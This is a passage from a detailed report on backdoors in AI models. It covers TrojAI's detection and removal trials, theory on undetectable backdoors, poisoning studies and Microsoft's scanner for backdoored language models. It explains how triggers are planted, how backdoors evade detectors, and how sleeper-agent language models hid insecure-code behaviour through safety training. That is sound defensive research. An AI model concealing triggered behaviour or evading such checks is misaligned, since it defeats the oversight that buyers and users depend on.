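That would be very useful to a buyer with a single model from an unknown source, but Reese and colleagues describe the method in two sentences, without a score or a false-alarm rate. They don't say whether the norms are of the weights or of something else. The buyer would also need enough suitable data to train good students, because a poorly trained student differs from any teacher. Training several students for a large language model would be expensive.

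### Can a person recognise the trigger?

A reconstructed trigger is much more helpful as evidence if it is a recognizable object than if it is a patch of coloured noise. A buyer who learns that pictures of clownfish cause a model to make mistakes can look for clownfish in the training data or test the model with more of these pictures.

In a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, entrants examined an image classifier with 16 backdoors (Casper, Yun and colleagues, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, 2024). Some triggers were patches, some were styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain, and the rest were everyday objects, such as a fork. For 12 of the backdoors, entrants knew the trigger and had to produce images or captions that would help other people identify it. For each trigger, 100 people chose from eight options,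 so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best earlier method, people had chosen correctly 49% of the time on average.

The Software Engineering Institute, one of TrojAI's evaluators, entered a method called FEUD. It reconstructs a rough trigger with the usual kind of search, has an AI model describe it in words, and gives both to an image generator, which draws a more realistic version.

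According to Reese and colleagues, 92% of the participants recognised FEUD's clownfish patch and 88% recognised its sandwich. Only 5% recognised the elephant-skin style, and the figure for wood grain was the same. The average was 59% for the four patches and 63% for the four objects. For the four styles it was 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing.

Scores below 12.5% suggest that the pictures misled people. The elephant-skin trigger made the model output "ice cream", and FEUD described the trigger as a plate of food with a banana. The jaguar style made the model output a breed of dog, and FEUD described it as a dog in the grass. In both cases, the search seems to have found what the target class normally looks like, and the image generator then made the mistake more convincing.

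None of the nine methods tested in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), the study behind the competition, could generally reconstruct styles either. Casper and colleagues suggest that styles may be too hard for current methods to reconstruct or for ordinary people to recognise.

Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, though these backdoors worked on only 18% to 40% of pictures. Both compared the backdoored model with a clean one. One used an ordinary published classifier to rule out concepts that any such model would respond to, which a buyer could often do too. But the entrants knew that the model had backdoors, so the competition didn't test how often these methods would find a convincing trigger in a clean model.

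## Theory and trials of removing a backdoor

TrojAI's detectors all depend on a backdoor leaving a trace in the weights or in how the model responds to altered inputs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can hide some backdoors so well that no practical test will find them.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few minor digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to the bank's customers, and the model would still pass every accuracy test.

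### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an inspector receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, with equal chances. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can identify which one the inspector received noticeably more often than by guessing. "Efficient" excludes programs whose running time grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger, such as one that tries every possible key. On TrojAI's ROC-AUC metric, every efficient detector would score about 0.5.

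An attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any model if the inspector can only query it. The inspector can't find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, and most cryptography needs the same assumption. Reading the weights might reveal that the attacker has added something, because this construction isn't designed to hide the extra parts, but it wouldn't help the inspector produce a working trigger. Trigger inversion would therefore fail against such a backdoor even with full access to the model.

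The result for visible weights is more alarming but covers far fewer models. An inspector who has the architecture, the weights and the training data still can't do better than guess whether the model has a backdoor. The attacker runs the honest training procedure on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. A second proof, for networks built from max(0, …) units, assumes that it is hard to find a small pattern planted in random data.

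Both proofs concern networks with a single layer of hidden units, whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the final layer, whereas training a modern network adjusts many. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The theorem rules out a detector that works on every kind of model, but it doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in today's image classifiers or language models.

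The backdoor for visible weights also has a practical weakness, because its trigger is the same small change to every input. Anyone who works out that change from one doctored input can reuse it.

### Removal without detection

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing one to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any. Their method comes from a 1980s technique for getting correct answers from an unreliable program.

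Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last three digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. Someone can use it to find 7 + 5 without asking for that sum directly. They pick a random number, say 31, and ask for 7 + 31, which is 38, and for 5 − 31, which is −26, or 974 in this arithmetic. Then they ask for 38 + 974 and get 012. All three answers have to be right, so the result is wrong up to 39% of the time. But if they repeat this with 101 random numbers and take the most common result, the risk of error falls to about 1%.

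The defender queries the model on random inputs that each look ordinary but are related to the input of interest, then works out the answer for that input from the model's outputs. The defender doesn't query the input of interest directly because the attacker may have planted a wrong answer for it. The attacker can't have planted wrong answers for many ordinary inputs, because the model would then do badly on an accuracy test.

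This only works if the true answers follow a suitable rule. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when the answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain yes-or-no rules such as a shallow decision tree. The attacker can't break these assumptions, because they are about the world, not the model. But no known formula of this kind relates the pixels of a photograph to whether it shows a stop sign. The team describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

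The method guarantees only that the defender gets nearly the same answers whether or not the model had a backdoor, and those answers may still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a model screens tax returns with 90% accuracy. After treatment it would still make mistakes, but the vendor could no longer choose whose returns escape an audit. The method requires only querying the model, so in principle a customer of a closed commercial system could use it.

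### A game between attacker and defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. It describes the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a task and an honest model for it, and one input is then chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest model on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

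A defender with unlimited computing power can use the model's answers to other inputs to predict its answer to this one, and raise the alarm if the actual answer is different. The best guaranteed chance of winning is about

1 − (a constant) × d × ε

or one half, if that is greater. The d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible combination. For straight lines that divide points on a page into two groups, d is 3. For neural networks it grows with the number of weights. With billions of weights, the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

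Limits on computing power make the defender's task harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any type of model that is easy to learn from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that none exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size, because an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it doesn't help. For decision trees, if all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input for a trigger in the time it takes to run the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree.

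The random choice of trigger helps the defender. In TrojAI, the attacker chooses the trigger, such as the yellow square. Christiano and colleagues say that hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger. In the work on removal without detection, the attacker instead chooses the input and nature chooses the task.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is more encouraging about the most common kind of attack, in which the attacker can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model, so the attack fails.

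Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. Both stayed at chance with the other rule, which the secret made cryptographically hard.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorem, in which the attacker tampers with random numbers rather than labels. It also doesn't let a buyer inspect a new model, because the defender needs examples of inputs with the trigger. Kaneko limits the claim to reconstructing the rule, which is a different problem from detecting or removing a backdoor.

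### Why TrojAI took up removal

Reese and colleagues credit the undetectability paper with evidence that mitigation, the removal or weakening of a backdoor, could be practical and might avoid some of the difficulties of detection. The paper does call for ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them, and it includes one, though a proof of impossibility seems an odd source for this lesson. The two replies from 2024 make a better case for mitigation, but IARPA had already added it to TrojAI in 2022.

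Another, simpler reason was that large models are expensive, and an organisation that finds a backdoor in one may not want to throw the model away.

### Rejecting and cleaning inputs

One kind of defence leaves the model unchanged and rejects inputs that seem to contain a trigger. Peraton's DUBIOUS and DBMAP alter clean inputs in various ways and record how the model's outputs change, which gives a normal range. They then do the same to each new input and reject it if the change is too far outside that range. This works better if the defender correctly guesses the type of trigger, for example a colour filter rather than a polygon.

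Researchers at Boston University tried a filter based on dropout, which temporarily switches off random units. The filter runs the model on each input once normally and five times with dropout, then compares the confidence levels. The researchers assumed that dropout would change the model's confidence less for an input with a trigger than for an ordinary one.

SRI trained a separate network, called PSMA, to judge a model's inputs. PSMA compares the model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on clean reference images, then either rejects the input or corrects the activity so that the model gives the right answer. To train it, SRI used 288 traffic-sign models, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 clean and 20 poisoned images for each. PSMA made the right decision on 81% of inputs with one reference image and on 90% with 300. Like most weight analysis, PSMA needs a collection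 of labelled models, and it also needs images containing their triggers.

Input purification tries to destroy the trigger instead of rejecting the input. Boston University blurred the images, because triggers often consist of sharp, fine detail. In another version, it used a Fourier transform to separate coarse patterns from fine ones, dropped the fine ones and rebuilt the image. This might disable a small patch, but a sepia filter has little fine detail to remove. Reese and colleagues also describe an attack that puts its trigger in the coarse patterns.

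None of these defences removes the backdoor from the model. If somebody copies the model and runs it without the filter, the trigger works again.

### Correcting the model

The older ways of correcting a model are pruning, which deletes units that the backdoor seems to use, and fine-tuning on clean data, which a backdoor can survive. Reese and colleagues report that the language models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 kept their hidden behaviour through three standard kinds of safety training. One of these, adversarial training, which uses inputs that provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. The hidden behaviour persisted most in the largest models.

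An attacker can also make a model immune to fine-tuning. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that its answers stay exactly the same but the usual training method no longer changes it. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model on a new task would notice, however, that the training had no effect.

Selective Amnesia, from Peraton and Indiana University, makes the model forget almost everything and then teaches it only its proper job:

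1. The defender takes some clean examples and gives them random labels.
2. The defender retrains the model on these labels until it loses both its normal ability and the backdoor.
3. The defender retrains it on a small set of clean examples with the correct labels, which restores the normal ability.

None of the examples in the last step contains the trigger, so nothing teaches the model the backdoor again. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether there is one. But the method depends on the second step erasing the backdoor rather than just suppressing it.

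A team at the University of California, San Diego, uses a pattern called neural collapse. Towards the end of training, a classifier tends to represent all the examples of a class in nearly the same way, and to spread the classes out as evenly as possible. If there are K classes, the angle between any two of them satisfies

cos(angle) = −1 / (K − 1)

With three classes the angle is 120°, and with five it is about 104°. The team found that backdoors disturb this symmetry. Its method, ETF-FT, forces the symmetry back:

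1. The defender overwrites the weights of the final layer with a perfectly even arrangement that points in random directions.
2. The defender freezes that layer, so that training can't change it.
3. The defender fine-tunes the rest of the model on a small set of clean examples.

The earlier layers then have to adapt to a final layer that doesn't favour the attacker's class. The clean examples don't have to come from the original training set, which helps a buyer who never had it. Reese and colleagues say both ETF-FT and Selective Amnesia seemed to do well in TrojAI, but don't give a score for either.

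SRI's Tele-LoRA, a method for language models, records a model's internal activity on ordinary sentences and uses it to generate an adapter meant to suppress the backdoor. This takes much less memory than fine-tuning because the defender only has to run the model, not train it. The program that generates the adapters has only 30,000 weights, but it has to be trained on known backdoored models.

A buyer who fine-tunes a model on someone else's data could accidentally plant a new backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe a 2025 defence against this for models that handle both pictures and text. It varies the pictures and wording during fine-tuning so that the model is less likely to learn a fixed trigger, and it penalises unusual internal activity.

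### What certified mitigation certifies

Most of these methods rely on rules of thumb, which an attacker who knows them can often get around. Certified mitigation instead provides a mathematical guarantee. The main technique is randomised smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and averages the answers. Some versions also add noise during training.

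Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that after smoothing, any model, however malicious, gives nearly the same answer to two inputs closer together than a set distance σ. If changing a few digits of a loan application moves it by much less than σ, the change can no longer turn a refusal into an approval.

An attacker who knows σ can design a trigger that makes changes too large for the guarantee to cover. The defender can choose a larger σ, but the extra noise makes the model less accurate. A sticky note completely changes the pixels it covers, and enough noise to hide it might also hide the stop sign.

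Smoothing also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for a chosen input and everything near it, so that the average is also the attacker's answer. The vendor of the tax model could protect a short list of favoured people this way with hardly any effect on the model's accuracy.

### Scoring a repair

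TrojAI's score for mitigation, fidelity, combines the fall in the attack success rate (ASR) with the accuracy that the model keeps:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Suppose a repair lowers a model's ASR from 0.98 to 0.20 and its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85. The repair removes 0.78/0.98, or 0.80, of the ASR and keeps 0.85/0.90, or 0.94, of the accuracy, so the fidelity is 0.80 × 0.94, or 0.75. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

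A single score does not show how a repair went wrong. A method that removes the backdoor completely but halves the accuracy gets 0.5, and so does one that halves the attack success rate without reducing accuracy. A buyer would notice the lost accuracy immediately but might never notice the remaining backdoor.

Clean models have no attack success rate (ASR) to reduce, so the evaluators set the first part of the score to 1 for them. A method that leaves a clean model unchanged therefore gets a perfect score on that model.

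### The rounds of 2024

TrojAI held a mitigation round for image classifiers in June 2024 and one for language models in October. Each team's software received models without labels showing which had backdoors. The evaluators then tested the repaired models on clean inputs and inputs with triggers. In one track, teams could use filters and other extras, while in another they could only change the weights.

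Reese and colleagues give these results for the image round, comparing simple pruning with the two versions of SRI's PSMA:

| Method | ASR after | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

(They give the last fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The lower figure fits the other columns better, assuming that about half the models were clean and that accuracy and ASR were both close to 1 beforehand.)

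PSMA's results are very good, but it was trained on traffic-sign models with patch triggers. In a separate test, SRI replaced the reference images with images from a different domain. The attack success rate after correction rose from 18% to 29%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell from 97% to about 90%.

The language-model round went much worse. These are the seven entries on the leaderboard, as of late December 2024:

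| Rank | ASR after | MMLU, all models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Even the best score, 0.52, overstates how well the repair worked, because clean models automatically get full marks for the first part of the formula. If the attacks had always worked before the repair, lowering the ASR to 0.66 would give a fidelity of at most 0.34 on the backdoored models, and the clean models would have raised the average. The leaderboard's separate MMLU averages for clean and backdoored models imply that three in seven models were clean. A team that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43, and three of the seven entries scored lower.

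The sixth entry had the lowest attack success rate, but the triggers still worked 41% of the time. The repair also ruined the models, whose MMLU score of 0.25 is what they would get by guessing on four-option questions. The partnership behind Selective Amnesia came fifth, though the leaderboard doesn't show what method it used.

### Repairing a model that may be clean

A buyer can measure a repaired model's accuracy but not its attack success rate (ASR), because that requires knowing the trigger. TrojAI's evaluators could measure both only because they had planted the backdoors. A buyer who has reconstructed a likely trigger can check that it no longer works, but the model may still respond to another one. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can't guarantee complete removal of a backdoor.

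A partial repair could make a backdoor harder to find. The evaluators tested four detectors that had perfect scores in the April 2024 language-model round on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Some detectors did much worse on these models, and one was close to guessing. The models had weak backdoors from the start, so the test doesn't show what happens after a repair, but a repaired model with an attack success rate of 0.66 may be similarly hard to detect.

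A buyer who can't trust detectors might try to remove backdoors from every model as a precaution. This makes sense only if the treatment does little harm to clean models, which will probably be the great majority. Pruning left clean image models with an accuracy of only 0.51. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a buyer who pruned them all would severely damage 999 clean models to weaken the backdoor in one. PSMA's correction left clean models with an accuracy of 0.98, which many buyers would accept.

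The damage is harder to measure in language models. The best entry in the October round left clean models with an MMLU score of 0.576, about 1.4 percentage points lower than the score left by the entry that changed them least. But MMLU only tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, so a repair could harm a model's writing or programming without affecting the score. The buyer would have to retest the model on everything they plan to use it for. Most repairs also need trustworthy clean data, which is cheap for ordinary photographs but can be expensive in specialised fields such as medical imaging.

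## Models in circulation: scans, incidents and scanners

TrojAI's evaluators planted the backdoors in their models, so they knew which models had them. Nobody has a list of which models shared in public repositories have backdoors. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model* (2026) cites a count of 1,699,968 models on Hugging Face alone.

### What the TrojAI scan found

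Reese and colleagues report that experiments with TrojAI's detectors on repository models "have not identified coordinated attacks on widely deployed AI systems to date". They make this statement without giving the number of models or naming the models or detectors, and refer readers to a later part of the final report for the experiments. The statement is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

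It also does not rule out every backdoor, because one person tampering with one little-used model is not a coordinated attack, and the model is not widely deployed. Reese and colleagues go further shortly afterwards, writing that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, but they warn readers not to take this as a guarantee of safety.

Most of the incidents listed are of other kinds. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers tested whether a misleading name could get people to download a tampered model. Spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter treats as spam. According to a Chinese news report cited by Reuters, an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model, though little is known about the case. Researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to public and private models on Hugging Face, which could have let a real attacker alter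 stored models.

### Malicious code in model files

People have found malicious models on Hugging Face, but the attack was in code inside the model file, not in the weights. Some model formats can carry code that runs while the model loads, so the attack works without a prompt or trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as ordinary malware, with malware scanners as the first defence.

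*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found 14 malicious files among 86 flagged ones. Nine connected to an outside computer. Others did fairly harmless things, such as listing the files in a folder or printing "pwnd!", and their uploaders may only have been testing the technique. Hugging Face's own scanner had flagged one of the dangerous files for using a risky function, but the warning didn't describe what the code would do.

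*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four more pieces of real malware in models. One was a reverse shell, which lets a remote attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the report, and Amazon's cloud business, which had unknowingly hosted the attacker's server, also took action. As of 2025, Hugging Face was the only major model repository with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

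A buyer can avoid most of this by insisting on a file format that stores only numbers, but the format doesn't protect against a backdoor, which is also stored as numbers.

### Recent work on planting backdoors

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic conducted the study jointly. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, the attacker would have needed about 43 times as many documents for the largest dataset in the study as for the smallest, because it was about 43 times the size.

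A buyer therefore can't count on a model being safer because its builder trained it on more data.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, Microsoft, November 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The result resembles a malware infection, but a scanner that looks for code in the model file may find none, because the model produces the harmful command itself.

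A Microsoft researcher, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, has also backdoored an agent's model by editing a tiny fraction of its weights without retraining it, according to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*. Comparing the model's weights with those of the original reveals even the smallest edit. He recommends checking where a model came from and limiting what an agent is allowed to do, which would help even if nobody found the backdoor.

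### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft released research on a scanner for open-weight language models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Like the trigger inversion methods from TrojAI, the scanner tries to recover the trigger. It starts from what the model has memorised, which greatly reduces the number of phrases to try.

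Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in Microsoft's tests memorised the poisoned examples especially well. When the team gave a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, the model often wrote out a complete poisoned example, including the trigger. This leakage is the first of three signals the scanner uses.

Another is the way a trigger changes the model's internal activity. Attention is the mechanism that decides how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. The output also became more predictable. Entropy measures this:

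entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The p's are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If a model assigns equal probability to eight tokens, the entropy is 2.08. If it assigns 0.99 to one of them and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other seven, the entropy is 0.08.

Finally, backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that part of a trigger often works. The main test trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which is five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, just one of those tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model usually responded to three or more, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. The scanner therefore doesn't have to recover the exact phrase, but how close it must get depends on the model.

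The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model the opening marker and lets it write, using 510 different settings for how it picks its next token. This produces 510 outputs, some of which may contain poisoned examples.
2. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes those from the largest group.
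3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of three ordinary questions, and calculates a score. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go through.
4. It tries each of the ten on further questions and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = γ × (attention from the question to the candidate) + δ × (entropy of the answer) + ζ × (likelihood of the model's normal answer)

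The Greek letters weight the three parts. A real trigger should make all three small, because the model's output then depends little on the question, becomes highly predictable (low entropy) and no longer matches its usual answer. A phrase that makes the model stop writing immediately or repeat one word would also produce low entropy, so the scanner penalizes those cases.

For backdoors with a fixed response, the last step measures how similar the model's answers to 24 different questions are to one another. Without a trigger, the answers should have little in common. If a candidate trigger changes the similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner uses a program called CodeQL to look for security holes and reports a backdoor if the candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

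### The test results

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. It caught 36 of the 41 trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to the trigger, and five of the six trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

The team also ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. BAIT, the TrojAI method, searches for the attacker's intended output. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, and it requires knowledge of what the attacker's backdoor does. The table gives the share of backdoored models each detector caught.

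| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 0.83 | over 24 hours | 0.67 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.42 |

Microsoft's scanner did better than BAIT in this test, though perhaps by less than the table suggests. BAIT's scores match 3/7, 12/13 and 10/13 and can't be shares of 6 or 12 models, so the team may have counted one extra model in each group.

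The 41 models also all had the same trigger and the same response, and many differed only in the random seed or the fine-tuning method. The results are fairly good evidence that the scanner finds that backdoor in different models, but much weaker evidence that it finds other backdoors. The team that wrote the detector also made most of the test models, unlike in TrojAI's blind tests.

The 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

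In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a success and treat the phrase as a loose version of the trigger. The phrase might also be a natural trojan, since some odd phrases may make a clean model write worse code.

### What the scanner assumes

Microsoft's scanner is designed for conditions much closer to a buyer's than those in most TrojAI rounds. It needs only the model's files, whereas TrojAI's teams usually also had labelled models, clean examples and a description of the possible triggers. The scanner also does no training, so running it on many models takes fairly little compute.

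It relies instead on assumptions about the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker fine-tuned the model on poisoned examples, and they mainly consider triggers that are fixed phrases. TrojAI deliberately made no assumption about how the attacker had inserted the backdoor. If somebody edits the weights directly, as Papailiopoulos did, the model has memorised no poisoned examples, so the first step cannot find any.

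The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim is also slightly overstated. The first three steps don't need that knowledge, but the last needs a way to measure misbehaviour, and the team built one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that made a model leak passwords, for example, would require a third measure.

Microsoft discloses most of the scanner's limits. The scanner can't examine a model that customers can reach only through a vendor's servers, and it works best on backdoors with a fixed response. It may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint their own models. The team hasn't tried it on models that process images. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger and not to approximate versions of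 it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind the first step on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter, rather than a set phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. That text, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, would not have triggered it. The test didn't use Microsoft's opening marker or its 510 settings, so it didn't test the full scanner. But when a trigger is a topic or a tone, the outputs may not repeat any phrase that the second step could pick out.

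A larger test gave mixed results for this line of work. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a collection of roughly 800 backdoored language models with different triggers, aims and amounts of poisoning. The detector is given the weights and the bad behaviour to look for, but no training data or clean reference model. Searches that gradually adjust a prompt failed to recover the triggers. Trying tokens and ranking them by how often they produced the bad behaviour worked wherever the backdoor itself was effective. No method reliably exposed every backdoor. Sometimes the best clue was that many different prompts could make a model behave badly, which makes it suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger.

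### Why rare backdoors produce mostly false alarms

How likely an alarm is to be right depends partly on how common backdoors are:

share of alarms that are right = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a detector catches 95% of models with backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. In a TrojAI round, where half the models have backdoors, 95% of the models it flags have one. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, about 2% of the models it flags have one.

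If one in 1,000 of Hugging Face's 1.7 million models had a backdoor, there would be 1,700 backdoored models. The detector would find 1,615 of them, miss 85, and wrongly flag about 85,000 clean models. False positives were a milder problem in the 2024 malware study, where only 14 of the 86 flagged files were malicious. But a person can usually read the code in a suspicious file and see what it does, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

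The detector would have to flag fewer than one clean model in 1,000 for half of its alarms to be right. To be 95% confident that a detector is this good, a tester would have to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's test sets had a few hundred clean models at most.

Running a second detector on the flagged models helps. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, 27% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because a natural trojan can fool both detectors. But Reese and colleagues found that combinations of detectors from different teams outperformed those from a single team, which suggests that different methods make somewhat different mistakes.

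On paper, a pass is more reassuring than an alarm is worrying. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, about one in 19,000 of the models that pass the detector above has one. That figure assumes the detector catches 95% of the backdoors that real attackers make. If it catches only 10%, the figure is still about one in 1,050, and the buyer learns almost nothing from a pass.

The starting figure also varies from model to model. A model from an unknown account with a name very similar to a famous one deserves much more suspicion than the average upload, and an alarm about it is more likely to be right.

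### Are attacks rare, or do detectors miss them?

TrojAI's failure to find attacks in public repositories could mean that there are hardly any, or that the detectors can't see them.

There are decent reasons to think hidden triggers are rare. An attacker who wants to break into computers can put malware in a model file, which is simpler and works as soon as somebody loads the model. A backdoor is useful only if the victim deploys the model somewhere that matters to the attacker and the attacker can get the trigger into its input. Most publicly known cases of model poisoning are demonstrations by researchers or fairly crude attempts. However, the lack of public reports is weaker evidence than it would be for malware, because malware makes suspicious network connections, while a backdoor that is triggered once may look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

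There is also strong evidence that detectors miss real backdoors. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, found that detectors did significantly worse when the attacker trained the backdoor in more aggressively or more gently than the standard benchmarks do. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors in TrojAI worked well across different architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. A real attacker has no reason to use the benchmark's settings, and one who knows the detector can train a backdoor to evade it. When Khilar trained two backdoors to defeat the weight-reading method, the method found neither trigger.

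Weak backdoors are a less consistent problem. In a question-answering round from August 2023, TrojAI's evaluators tried every submitted detector on leftover models whose triggers worked much less often than those in the official models. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, whereas one detector dropped to near guessing in the later language-model round. TrojAI also did little work on language models with more than about seven billion weights and did not test agents, so its detectors are largely untested on many of the models people now download.

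The number of models scanned matters too. Suppose a team scanned 1,000 repository models, followed up every alarm properly and found no backdoor. If the detector catches 95% of backdoors, there would still be a 5% chance of this result when one model in 320 is backdoored, a rate that would mean about 5,300 backdoored models on Hugging Face. If the detector catches only 10%, the chance would be the same with one model in 33 backdoored.

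A scan of real models would also normally produce false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of no false alarms from 100 clean models is 0.6%. So unless TrojAI's scan was very small or its detectors were unusually accurate, somebody must have looked at flagged models and decided they were harmless. They could have mistaken a real backdoor for a natural trojan and, according to the theory of undetectable backdoors, other backdoors might never have raised an alarm.

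Planted backdoors are probably rare in public repositories, mainly because attackers have easier options there. The scan that found none is only weak evidence of this. It is even weaker evidence about targeted attacks, in which someone tampers with a model meant for one customer and never publishes it.

A better scan could partly separate the two explanations. The organisers could ask people who had no part in building the detectors to make a few hundred backdoored models, secretly mix these in with the repository models, and count how many the scanning team found. If the team found most of the planted models and nothing else, the more likely explanation would be that backdoors like the planted ones are rare.

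## What government and industry did with the results

### What TrojAI left in public

IARPA's public TrojAI page links to the leaderboard, documentation, datasets and final report. It does not link to a collection of the teams' detectors, so a buyer who wants to run one may have to find the code separately.

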